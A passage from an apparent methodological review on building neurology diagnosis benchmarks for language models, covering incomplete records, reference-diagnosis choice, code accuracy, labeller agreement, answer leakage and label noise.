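The size of the bias depends on how much worse a model does on incomplete records. Several teams have estimated the drop by deleting information from cases and testing the same model again.

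Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on 469 cases from medical exams and a journal's picture quiz, hiding one kind of information at a time. The cases covered eight specialties, including neurology. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a small model from Alibaba decide between two types of tumour using real hospital records of 181 patients with liver cancer.

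In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared two versions of 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. A language model wrote one version from the finished hospital record, a method many benchmark developers use. The other contained only what staff noted when the patient arrived, such as the main complaint and blood pressure, along with past illnesses, allergies and family history. Four models had to pick the correct diagnosis group out of 50.

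| Cases | What the researchers removed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Exam and quiz cases | Laboratory results | −19.8 |
| | Imaging results | −16.6 |
| | Symptoms | −7.2 |
| | Physical examination | −7.1 |
| Liver cancer records | Written conclusions | −6.1 |
| | Imaging | −13.3 |
| Emergency admissions | Nearly everything not known at arrival | −14.2 |

The figures for exam cases may not carry over to neurology, where the history and examination are often more informative than a blood test. Exam cases also contain few irrelevant details, so deleting one does more damage than it would in a long hospital record. There is less evidence from neurology. *Large language models for neurology*, a review, describes a test in which GPT-4 had to locate strokes from 46 case descriptions. Most of its errors came from incomplete input or gaps in reasoning, but the review doesn't separate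 the two.

The liver cancer model was still right for 143 of the 181 patients without any imaging. Some of these were surely lucky guesses, since there were only two possible answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a record is useless because it lacks an "essential" test.

In the emergency cases, average accuracy fell from 39.7% to 25.4%. Deleting the names of diagnoses from both versions left the gap unchanged, so simple answer leakage did not cause it. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because MIMIC-IV has no notes taken at the bedside on arrival, and some of the lost information was probably available to the doctors at the time. The result still matters for exclusion rules because developers apply them to finished files. A record that looks complete after discharge was incomplete when the doctor first had to act, and a model deployed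 in an emergency department would receive the incomplete version.

A developer can use these figures to roughly estimate the bias. If 10% of a department's records lack imaging and a model would lose 17 points on them, excluding them raises its score by about 0.10 × 17 = 1.7 points. The estimate is rough because the researchers chose what to delete, whereas in a hospital tests are usually missing for a reason, such as the patient being too well to need a scan or too unstable to be moved.

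### Should unanswerable records stay out?

The argument for excluding incomplete records is that a question no model can answer doesn't help measure ability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records contain too little evidence for any diagnosis, so models can get them right only by luck. If two models get none of them right and score 80% and 70% on the other 900, their overall scores are 72% and 63%. The test then understates how well both models do on answerable records and narrows the gap between them from 10 points to 9. The reference diagnosis for an incomplete record may also depend on something the doctor saw but didn't write down, in which case no model could work it out from the text.

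The argument against exclusion is that doctors have to deal with incomplete records. Part of diagnosis is recognising when there isn't enough evidence and knowing which test would provide it. If every record in a benchmark supports a firm answer, the score can't show whether a model would express uncertainty when the evidence is weak or confidently diagnose a stroke from a tingling hand alone.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different records. Developers should repair or leave out an item if they lost the information themselves. If the treating doctors never had it either, the item is a fair test, as long as the scoring accepts "I can't tell" as a correct answer.

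Some questions about a patient can be answered even when the record is incomplete. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood flow to the brain). A score of two or more means high risk.

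A case with missing information is decidable if the lowest possible score reaches the threshold for high risk or the highest possible score stays below it. For example, a 60-year-old woman who has had a stroke already has two points, so her risk is high even if her record doesn't mention whether she is diabetic. A 60-year-old man with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no earlier stroke has one point or two, depending on whether he is diabetic, so he can't be classified until his diabetes status is known.

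The same reasoning applies to a diagnosis. A missing EEG is irrelevant if the scan shows a fresh stroke that explains all the symptoms, but it may be decisive after an unexplained blackout. Reviewers should therefore ask whether any realistic result of the missing test would change the diagnosis. A rule that drops every record with an empty field will lose many usable ones. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) found that 14 of 33 medical questions were still answerable after software had deleted the second half of the user's last message.

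### Repairing, reporting and scoring incomplete records

The easiest way to reduce extraction losses is to improve the extraction itself. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a dataset that sorts the contents of MIMIC's discharge summaries into tables. When its developers used it to recreate an existing diagnostic benchmark, every model they tested did at least as well as on the original. The tables also separate examinations at admission from those at discharge, so benchmark developers can remove findings that doctors made only after they knew the diagnosis.

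Developers can sometimes fill in a missing value using other information in the patient's record, but this can reveal the answer. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025), a language model suggested diagnosis codes that could stand in for missing health measurements. At least one of two clinicians endorsed 243 of the 275 codes (88%). This may work well for research on general health, but in a diagnostic benchmark, replacing a missing blood sugar value with a diabetes code reveals that the patient has diabetes.

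Developers should publish a flow chart that counts the records they excluded for each reason, as Ferber and colleagues did for their selection. With only a total, readers can't tell how many exclusions removed faulty data and how many removed ordinary patients. If the chart shows that, of 200 excluded records, 90 had no scan, 60 lost results during export, 30 contained contradictions and 20 had no clear diagnosis, readers can see that 60 were damaged while the benchmark was being built and that most of the others came from ordinary patients. The chart should count duplicates and records dropped by random sampling separately, because those exclusions are unrelated to completeness.

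Developers can also keep the incomplete records as a separate test set and report a score for each set. Clinicians then need to settle the diagnosis in only a random sample of the excluded records. Suppose that developers exclude 300 of 1,000 records, draw 60 of the 300 at random and find that a model is right on 30 of them. Its accuracy on the excluded records is about 50%, give or take 13 points. Because these records are only 30% of the total, they add about 0.3 × 13 ≈ 4 points of uncertainty to the overall accuracy. If the model is right on 80% of the kept records, the developers could report about 71% for the whole department instead of a range from 56% to 86%.

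This method works only when someone knows the correct diagnosis, perhaps from a later visit. For patients whose illness nobody could identify, the reference answer has to be that the evidence is insufficient.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) presents Safe-Psych, a set of 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, each labelled by whether it contains enough information for a diagnosis. Two psychiatrists judged the notes independently. They agreed that 81% were sufficient and 9% were not, and a senior colleague settled the remaining 10%. Insufficient notes are probably more common at the hospital than in the dataset, because the team had already filtered the notes for sufficient detail. However, de-identification may have made some sufficient notes insufficient, because the team removed patients' own words and references to specific relatives.

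Presacan and colleagues allowed nine models to withhold a diagnosis, but most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases with insufficient notes. The most cautious model, Mistral 3.1 24B, withheld a diagnosis more often when it should have, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. A benchmark therefore has to report both kinds of error. Among the notes on which the psychiatrists agreed, nine in ten were sufficient, so a model that always gave a diagnosis would be right to give one 90% of the time without recognising any of the insufficient notes.

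Watanabe and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Eight models were nearly perfect when the record contained every item of a clinical score. When missing items made a case undecidable, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised this only 11% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step raised the figure to 57%, and encouraging caution did not raise it further. With the same encouragement, Llama 4 Maverick recognised more of the undecidable cases but also gave up on more of the decidable ones. In 102 of the 125 errors the team analysed, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item.

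*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for brain scans. Researchers removed slices from MRI scans of patients with either a glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, or a metastasis, which has spread from elsewhere. A neuroradiologist who viewed 30 of the shortened scans was unsure of the diagnosis every time. GPT-5.4 answered "unsure" for 73% of the shortened scans of one type and 90% of another. When it was explicitly guided to give that answer if the evidence was insufficient, the rates rose to 80% and 98%, and its answers on the full scans hardly changed. Missing slices may be easier to notice than a missing sentence in a psychiatric note.

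A model that is allowed to abstain could do so just to avoid hard cases, so the wording of the instruction matters. *ROUNDS* (2026), which tests how models revise diagnoses, allows abstention only when the information is "genuinely insufficient" and adds, "Do NOT abstain merely because the case is difficult".

Ordinary accuracy favours guessing over abstaining, because only a guess can be counted as correct. Developers can change this by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong diagnosis −c, answering earns an average of p − c × (1 − p) points, where p is the probability that the diagnosis is correct. This is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer when its diagnosis is more than 50% likely to be correct, and with c = 3, more than 75%. Clinicians should set the penalty, because a wrong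 diagnosis of migraine does more harm to a patient with a brain haemorrhage than to one with a tension headache.

Someone also has to decide whether a free-text reply counts as an abstention. Afrasyab had four language models and two independent clinicians judge 50 replies to shortened medical questions. The language models rated 66% to 84% of the replies as showing appropriate uncertainty, while the clinicians rated 52% and 70% that way. The language models also rated replies from their own company's models somewhat more favorably. Developers can avoid much of this disagreement by requiring a fixed answer for abstentions, such as "insufficient evidence", which a simple program can count.

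## Deciding the correct diagnosis for each record

Developers need a reference diagnosis for each record they choose. A hospital file usually contains several candidates, written by different people at different times and for different purposes. In hard cases these can disagree, and a model's score then depends on which one the developers picked.

### Five answers for one patient

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman has high blood pressure and a history of migraines in her thirties. One morning, tingling spreads from her right fingers to her face over 20 minutes, and she struggles to find words. Everything clears within an hour, she has no headache and a CT scan is normal. She may have had a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain. Or she may have had a migraine aura, a passing disturbance of sensation, vision or speech that sometimes comes without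 a headache.

| Kind of diagnosis | Who makes it, and when | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Admission diagnosis | Emergency doctor, within hours | Suspected TIA |
| Discharge diagnosis | Ward doctor, the next day | TIA |
| Billing code | Hospital coder, after discharge | G45.9, unspecified TIA |
| Panel diagnosis | Three neurologists, months later, from the file | Migraine with aura, by two votes to one |
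| Diagnosis confirmed by follow-up | Clinic, after a clear MRI and four similar attacks, two of them with headache | Migraine with aura |

A model that answers "migraine with aura" is wrong by the first three standards and right by the last two.

The admission diagnosis is a working guess, and doctors often lean towards the more dangerous possibility until they can rule it out. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, rated the admission diagnoses of 158 patients who turned out to have rare blood diseases. Only 94 (59%) were correct or pointed in the right direction. The percentage would be higher for common diseases.

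The discharge diagnosis takes the test results into account, but it can still repeat a first guess because no result contradicted it. The woman's normal CT, for example, fits both a TIA and a migraine.

Hospitals assign billing codes mainly to get paid. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation*, a Taiwanese study of coding software, explains that payment in Taiwan depends largely on the codes.

Earlier research cited in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* found error rates from 3% to 30%, and coders agreed on as few as 60–80% of complex cases. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* that secondary diagnoses are especially likely to be omitted.

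A panel of specialists can correct the treating doctors' diagnosis, but it usually has only the written record. If nobody recorded whether the tingling spread gradually up the arm or started all at once, the neurologists on the panel can't ask the patient.

Confirmation by pathology means that somebody examined tissue, such as a biopsy of a brain tumour. A TIA leaves no tissue to examine, and Cereda, George and colleagues (2016) write in *Inter-rater agreement analysis of the Precise Diagnostic Score* that no definitive criteria exist to confirm one. Follow-up helps, but it can mislead. A stroke three months later would make a TIA more likely without proving it, and aspirin might prevent a stroke that would have supported the diagnosis.

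An early MRI is the best available check on a TIA diagnosis, and it often contradicts specialists' diagnoses. HealthDay's *Accuracy of Clinical Diagnosis in TIA Called Into Question* (2015) describes 143 patients, of whom experienced stroke neurologists had diagnosed 87 with a TIA and 56 with some other brief attack. Fresh damage was about equally common in both groups. Pain's *Even low-risk suspected TIAs should have MRI scan* reports that stroke neurologists in the DOUBT study were wrong about a third of patients with minor TIA-like events.

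The slow spread of the woman's tingling is a classic sign of migraine, but it doesn't settle the diagnosis. *Field-testing the explicit diagnostic criteria for transient ischemic attack* examined a checklist that treats aura-like symptoms as atypical of a TIA. The checklist recognised 90% of 59 patients whose brief symptoms came from a stroke visible on a scan, so it missed about six. Mistaking migraine for stroke can also lead to the wrong treatment. A review cited in *Reviewing migraine-associated pathophysiology and its impact on elevated stroke risk* found that 18% of wrongly given clot-dissolving treatments went to people with migraine.

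Developers should choose the reference diagnosis based on what they want to claim. Discharge diagnoses can show how often a model agrees with the ward's doctors. To show how often the model is right, developers need confirmed diagnoses where they exist and panel diagnoses elsewhere, and they need to note in each record which kind it has.

### How accurate diagnosis codes are in neurology

Researchers check diagnosis codes by comparing them with a chart review or an expert's judgement. They usually report the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of patients with the code who have the disease. Sensitivity is the same as recall.

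| Disease and source of the codes | Precision |
|---|---|
| Stroke, main hospital code, UK Biobank | 94% |
| Stroke, any source, UK Biobank | 79% |
| TIA, main code, Canadian emergency departments | 76% |
| Alzheimer's disease, a Californian hospital system | 82%, or 60–90% depending on unclear cases |
| Spinal muscular atrophy in adults, one US health system | 27% |

Stroke codes are the most dependable. *Accuracy of identifying incident stroke cases from linked health care data* examined 225 UK Biobank participants with a stroke code. Precision reached 97% when a hospital and a family doctor had both coded a stroke, but only a third of the cases met that condition. A systematic review, *Validity of Diagnostic Codes for Acute Stroke in Administrative Databases*, found precision of at least 82% in most studies of the main codes for ischaemic stroke, but 68% or less in 12 of 21 studies that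 used the full range of cerebrovascular codes to find acute strokes.

Diagnosis codes can have high precision but poor recall. *Moderate sensitivity and high specificity of emergency department administrative data* covered 417 patients, 163 of whom stroke neurologists judged to have had a TIA. Only about 60 of those 163 had TIA as their main code, a sensitivity of 36.8%. About 19 other patients also had that code but had actually had a stroke or something else. A benchmark that took its TIA cases from these codes would leave out most of the TIAs, and probably the less obvious ones.

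For Alzheimer's disease, some of the uncertainty comes from the reference standard, which is the reviewers' reading of the notes. *Exposure to autoimmune disorders is associated with increased Alzheimer's disease risk* compared diagnosis codes with the notes of 50 people, ten of whom had dementia of an unclear type. The codes' precision was 82% without those ten, but could be from 60% to 90% depending on whether the reviewers counted them as having Alzheimer's.

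Diagnosis codes are least reliable for rare diseases. *Diagnostic Code Ambiguity and Misclassification of Adults With Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (Holly, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found genetic confirmation of this inherited muscle-wasting disease in fewer than one in three adults with the code. Some diseases have no code of their own, including MOGAD, in which the immune system attacks the insulation of nerve fibres. *Unmet needs in the care of patients with neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder* reports that German practitioners code MOGAD in many different ways.

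A code's accuracy also varies between departments. *Validation of ICD codes for the identification of patients with functional seizures* studied attacks that resemble epilepsy but don't come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain. An older code for them was precise in a specialised epilepsy unit, where such attacks are common, but not elsewhere in the hospital, so developers can't assume a published figure holds for their own records. Codes are good for finding candidate records, but in most of neurology somebody still has to read the notes before assigning the reference diagnosis.

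### Labelling by hand

Before labelling records by hand, labellers need a written guideline on whether a brief attack with fresh damage on MRI counts as a TIA or a stroke. Under the American Heart Association's 2009 definition, it is a stroke. They also need rules on how to handle "possible TIA", how detailed the diagnoses should be, and whether to list old conditions such as high blood pressure. Without such rules, two neurologists who agree completely about a patient can still write different lists. A trial on 20 or 30 records will usually show where the guideline is unclear.

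Next, at least two clinicians read each record independently. *Serum biomarkers for the early diagnosis of TIA*, the protocol of the Dutch MIND-TIA study, is a good example to follow.

Three neurologists first judge the case independently, using a summary that includes the patient's own account, the scan reports and six months of follow-up. They don't see the blood test results that the study is meant to evaluate. The equivalent in a benchmark is to hide the tested models' answers from the people deciding the diagnosis.

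The developers then measure agreement before anyone discusses the cases. Suppose two neurologists, A and B, sort 100 records of brief attacks.

| | B: TIA | B: not TIA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: TIA | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A: not TIA | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 85 records, but they would agree on some by luck even if they assigned labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

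κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chooses TIA for 40% of records and B for 35%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%. Both would reject it for 0.60 × 0.65 = 39%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.53, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa falls when one answer is rare, because chance agreement is then high. In *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register*, two readers agreed on whether the patient had ever had a TIA for 91.9% of 111 Norwegian patients, yet kappa was only 0.54. The UK Biobank reviewers agreed on stroke 91% of the time, but their kappa was 0.7. Developers should therefore publish the full table along with kappa. For records with several diagnoses, they can calculate kappa separately for each common disease.

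Neurologists agree less about transient ischemic attacks than about most strokes. Castle, Mlynash and colleagues (2010) reported this in *Agreement Regarding Diagnosis of Transient Ischemic Attack Fairly Low Among Stroke-Trained Neurologists*. Cereda and colleagues responded to the problem with a score based on well-defined symptoms and scan findings, which works much like a detailed guideline.

The last step is adjudication, which settles the disagreements. The MIND-TIA neurologists meet to discuss them and then vote. A researcher leads the meeting and supplies the data but stays out of the discussion. Voting improves on a single reader if their errors are unrelated. If each of three neurologists is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with a probability of

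0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

The gain is smaller when they tend to make the same mistakes, or when a senior colleague persuades the others.

A written rule can replace some of the discussion. In *Rapid Assay Diagnostic for Acute Stroke Recognition (RADAR)*, a study protocol, a clinician records a definite or probable diagnosis, and a neuroradiologist reads the scan without knowing that diagnosis. If they still disagree after the team has checked the data, the scan result determines the final diagnosis. This rule is consistent and easy to audit, but it can't help when the scan is normal, as it often is after a TIA or a migraine.

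### When specialists review the ward's diagnoses

Few benchmarks compare their panel's diagnoses with those made on the ward. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, which tested ten models, did so with records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The study excluded suspected strokes without brain imaging. Of its 539 cases, 178 (33%) concerned the brain or spinal cord, more than any other group.

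Panels of two senior specialists reviewed 300 of the cases. The team picked 139 mostly at random, with some balancing across diseases, and 161 because the models' answers differed strongly from the ward's diagnosis. The two specialists read each file separately, agreed on a diagnosis and only then looked at the ward's diagnosis and one model's answer. This order protects against anchoring. But the specialists were internists and paediatricians, so a neurologist may not have reviewed the neurological cases.

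Each panel recorded whether it agreed with the ward, but the paper gives no overall rate of disagreement. The closest substitute is ratings from three language models of how well each ward diagnosis matched the panel's, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ward diagnoses averaged 2.88 for the mostly random cases and 2.58 for the disputed ones. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored 3.45 and 3.28.

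The team also calculated a score that combined the match with the quality of the alternatives considered and the risk to the patient. In the mostly random group, 20% of the ward's diagnoses scored below 2, the team's threshold for a severe safety risk. But the language models scored answers about a point lower than the specialists did. When the team adjusted the scores to the specialists' scale and used a cut-off low enough to exclude only the worst answers, one of the 139 ward diagnoses fell below it. The ward and the panels clearly differed often, but these scores can't be used to work out what share of the ward's diagnoses were wrong.

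The panels made mistakes too. The team's most senior specialists reconsidered the 20 cases in which the models and the first panel disagreed most. When scored against the senior panels' diagnoses, the first panels got 2.57 and the models averaged 2.93, and nine of the ten models beat the first panels. The sample is small, and the team chose these cases for their disagreement, so little can be inferred from them about the other 280. The senior specialists had also seen the answers from both the models and the first panels, which may have influenced them. Still, a developer who treats a two-person panel as infallible will probably mark some correct answers wrong in the hardest cases.

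Expert panels need not be very expensive. The Johannesburg panels cost about $40 a case, so 1,000 records would cost about $40,000. Specialists in richer countries would cost more.

### Labels from text patterns and language models

Software can label thousands of records that no panel has time to read. The simplest method is keyword search. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis* on the discharge summaries of 11,329 patients at a Chinese hospital. A program used keywords in the admission diagnosis to label the type of diabetes, diabetic kidney disease and metabolic syndrome (a cluster of risk factors such as obesity, high blood pressure and high blood sugar).

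The best models reached an F1 of 0.951 for the type of diabetes, 0.650 for metabolic syndrome and 0.570 for kidney disease. The diabetes score is less impressive than it looks, because 90.5% of the patients had type 2 and a program that always answered "type 2" would be right that often. The best model was right 95.2% of the time. In a smaller set with equal numbers of each type, the best F1 was 0.774.

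Yang and colleagues conclude that models are weak at applying diagnostic rules, though they acknowledge that missing test results and automatic labels may have affected the scores. The labels could explain much of this apparent weakness. Metabolic syndrome requires three of five criteria, and every patient met one by having diabetes, yet only a third had the label. A doctor who lists diabetes, high blood pressure and high blood fats separately may never write "metabolic syndrome". The keyword search then counts the syndrome as absent, and a model that applies the rule correctly is marked wrong.

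Word searches also pick up terms that mean something else. *Health inequalities in outpatient neurological conditions across a large UK urban population* describes software that extracted "hypertension" from "idiopathic intracranial hypertension", which is raised pressure inside the skull, not high blood pressure. A plain search for "neuropathy" would match "no sign of neuropathy". Even a perfect search can only reproduce what the doctor wrote. *Neurological symptoms and physical exam findings 6–11 months post-COVID-19*, which sorted neurology patients by keywords, describes the resulting diagnoses as only clinical hypotheses.

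Language models can take context into account. Mukherjee and colleagues had 46 of them identify which of 29 conditions each of 380 American hospital notes showed. The best F1 scores were about 72%, from models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 66.7% recall and 78.8% precision. For every 100 conditions that the human readers had marked, it found about 67 and added about 18 that they had not marked.

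The human labels in this study are open to question. A medical student labeled the 180 notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labeled the 200 from the other, both supervised by a senior radiologist. The resident marked "other neurologic disorders" in 59% of notes and the student in 28%. The patients may have differed, or the readers may have understood the category differently. Because each note had only one reader, no kappa can be calculated to help distinguish between these explanations.

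Newer models do better, at least on the related task of assigning diagnosis codes to symptoms. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on this task with 500 notes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Anyone can inspect text-pattern rules and rerun them with the same result, but one bad rule mislabels every record it matches. Language models handle negation and unusual wording better, but their labels are harder to explain. Neither method is a good source of final reference diagnoses for a benchmark that tests diagnosis, but both can help find likely cases.

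### Keeping ambiguous cases separate

Adjudication always produces an answer, even when the specialists remain divided. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts such cases in a separate group. Its reference answers are not diagnoses but four levels of how urgently a patient needs care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Separating the cases that divide specialists would also work for diagnoses.

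Five emergency physicians independently rated each of 667 cases, choosing either a level or the boundary between two neighbouring levels. Cases whose ratings were too far apart on average went into an ambiguous group of 217, about a third of the total. The other 450, together with 247 cases that had usable labels from earlier datasets, formed a consensus group of 697.

Linzmayer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters and counts small disagreements less than large ones. Alpha was 0.863 for the consensus cases that the physicians had rated and 0.041, barely above chance, for the ambiguous ones. The team had sorted the cases by agreement, so a large gap was inevitable. The more informative result is that a third of the cases were ambiguous even though all the raters were board-certified specialists.

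The team calculated ordinary accuracy only on the 527 consensus cases with a single clear level. Scores ranged from 53% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85% for Claude Opus 4.7. For the ambiguous cases, the team asked each model the same question five times and compared the spread of answers with that of the physicians' ratings. No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers usually varied less than the physicians' ratings. This is a rough measure of uncertainty, since a model can give the same answer five times and still express doubt in its explanation.

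Forcing a single answer onto ambiguous cases would have added little. Another expert reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous ones and agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six.

A neurology benchmark could treat doubtful TIAs in the same way. If three of five neurologists choose TIA and two choose migraine, a model that answers "migraine" gets no credit under a majority label, just like one that answers "brain tumour". Developers could instead accept both diagnoses, or award 0.6 points for TIA, 0.4 for migraine and none for anything else. They should report these cases separately, because partial credit is not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

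### Removing the answer from the record

A sound reference diagnosis is of little use if the input reveals it. Deleting the diagnosis field is rarely enough to prevent this answer leakage. Yang and colleagues hid the admission diagnosis from the models but kept the section on the hospital stay. Doctors write that section after settling on a diagnosis, so it may name the type of diabetes or describe a treatment that implies it.

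In a study of rare blood diseases, Yu and colleagues removed diagnostic statements from the admission notes, scan reports and pathology reports but kept the descriptions of what doctors saw. Seven models then each listed ten possible diagnoses for each patient. OpenAI's o1-preview performed best, listing the correct diagnosis in 70.3% of cases.

The remaining descriptions still differed in how strongly they pointed to the disease. Yu and colleagues counted diagnostic keywords per 1,000 Chinese characters and found significantly fewer in records of the four diseases that were hardest for the models, including POEMS syndrome. Those records may have contained less evidence, or the keywords in the other records may have come close to naming the disease. The models may also have learned less about the four hard diseases, which had all attracted far fewer publications than every easier one except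 acquired haemophilia. Rerunning the models without the keywords would help distinguish these explanations.

The woman with the tingling hand shows how the decisions look in practice.

| Text in the record | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Discharged with a diagnosis of TIA" | Remove | It states the answer |
| "Aspirin started to prevent a further TIA" | Remove | The treatment followed from the diagnosis |
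| "Migraines in her thirties" | Keep | The doctors knew this before the attack |
| "MRI shows no fresh damage" | Keep | It is a finding |
| "Symptoms probably due to migraine", at the end of the MRI report | Remove, or test both ways | It is the radiologist's conclusion |

Deleting every match for the word "migraine" would remove the patient's medical history along with the answer, so someone has to read each match and decide whether it describes that history or states the diagnosis for the present attack.

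Scan reports are the most difficult, because even a plain description can come close to giving the diagnosis, as with the cerebellar bleed in Shen and colleagues' example. Radiologists also use terms like the "hummingbird sign", a shrunken midbrain that strongly suggests progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease related to Parkinson's. Removing such findings would make the test unrealistic, but keeping them gives the model credit for some of the radiologist's work.

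The Johannesburg study measured by accident how much the radiology reports contributed to the models' scores. The team first gave the models blurred, unreadable images of the reports, then later repeated the test with legible ones. The models had the scans both times, but scores rose by about 6% on average when the reports were legible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 2.90 to 3.28 out of 5, while Claude Opus 4.1 did not improve.

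A workable rule is to keep every finding the doctors had when they made the diagnosis and remove whatever they wrote afterwards. Developers can keep the written conclusions in scan reports if the benchmark is meant to imitate a neurologist who receives such reports, but should keep only the descriptions if it is meant to test reasoning from findings. They can also run the test with and without the conclusions and publish the difference. For records such as the cerebellar bleed, where the finding is the diagnosis, they can report a separate score so that easy cases don't hide poor results on the rest.

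### What wrong labels do to a score

Some reference diagnoses will be wrong however carefully the developers work. The earlier example of a model that drops from 90% to 72% follows a general formula for unrelated errors that never match, in which a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong reference diagnoses:

observed score = a × (1 − e)

If a model's true accuracy is a = 90% and the share of wrong reference diagnoses is e = 10%, the observed score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Even a perfect model would score only 90%.

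The formula fails when the model and the labeller make the same mistakes. Suppose a ward calls every brief attack a TIA, the coder copies this, and a model trained on similar hospital records has learned to do the same. For a patient who had a migraine, the model's answer and the reference diagnosis are both TIA, so the model gets a point. The table shows 100 records with ten wrong reference diagnoses and a model that is truly right on 90.

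| Wrong reference diagnoses that the model repeats | Both right | Same wrong diagnosis | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with unrelated errors | 81 | 0 | 81% |
| 5 of 10 | 85 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 of 10 | 90 | 10 | 100% |

Shared errors can also rank the worse model first. Suppose a second model is right on only 85 records but repeats eight of the ten wrong reference diagnoses. It matches the reference on those eight and on the 83 records where both are right, so it scores 91%. The better model, whose errors are unrelated to those in the reference, scores 81%.

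Shared errors are a particular danger when one language model labels the records and another takes the test. In the Johannesburg study, the models tended to do well and badly on the same cases, with an average correlation of about 0.59 between their scores. The correlation was highest among OpenAI's models. Some of it reflects cases that are hard for everyone or errors by the panels, but the models' mistakes are still not independent. A benchmark labelled by one company's model may therefore favour that company's other models.

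Developers can estimate the share of reference diagnoses that are wrong by having a panel relabel a random sample of records without seeing the existing diagnoses, preferably using follow-up data. If the panel finds that 10% are wrong, and those errors seem unrelated to the model's, dividing the model's observed score by 0.9 gives a rough estimate of its true accuracy. But if the 10% estimate is right and a model scores 96%, it must match wrong reference diagnoses on at least 6% of the records.

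## What makes a record benchmark difficult

A case is difficult if reaching the diagnosis takes a lot of clinical reasoning, such as weighing findings that support different diagnoses. Low scores alone don't prove that a benchmark contains difficult cases, because long records, many reference diagnoses, missing evidence, wrong references and poor answer matching can also lower scores.

Two invented records show the difference. In the first, a 66-year-old man has had stiffness, slow movements and repeated falls for a year. His doctor suspected Parkinson's disease, but the usual drug hasn't helped and he has trouble looking down. The record is half a page long and has one reference diagnosis, progressive supranuclear palsy. A model has to treat early falls and restricted eye movements as evidence against Parkinson's.

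In the second record, a woman has a stroke that is obvious on the scan. Her file is 20 pages long, mostly normal blood results, and has nine reference diagnoses, including a vitamin deficiency and an old fracture. A medical student could name the stroke, but a model that names only the stroke gets an F1 of 0.20.

| Cause of a low score | Neurological example | How a developer can test for it |
|---|---|---|
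| Demand on reasoning | Early falls argue against Parkinson's disease | Have specialists classify the model's errors |
| Long input | One low sodium value among 300 normal results | Delete the normal results and run the model again |
| Many reference diagnoses | A stroke plus eight older conditions | Score only the main diagnosis |
| Missing evidence | The file lacks the EEG that settled the diagnosis | Ask specialists whether the text supports a diagnosis |
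| Wrong reference diagnosis | A migraine aura labelled as a TIA | Have a panel relabel a sample |
| Answer matching | The scorer treats two names for one disease as different | Have clinicians check a sample of the scorer's decisions |

Qiu and colleagues classified errors in this way on a small scale. Their model misdiagnosed 31 of 225 cases in all five runs. An investigator read its explanations for all 31 and recorded whether it had mentioned the correct disease, whether it had listed alternatives, and whether it had committed to a diagnosis even though a key test was missing.

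### Is XMEMRs harder than NEEMRs?

Shen and colleagues describe XMEMRs as more challenging and realistic than NEEMRs because its records contain fuller test data. The claim about realism is reasonable, since a model used in a hospital would have to read such data. The claim about difficulty is weaker, because more evidence usually makes a patient easier to diagnose.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. The system ranked the true disease first 71.4% of the time when it had only the patient's history, and 93.3% of the time after it retrieved examination findings and test results.

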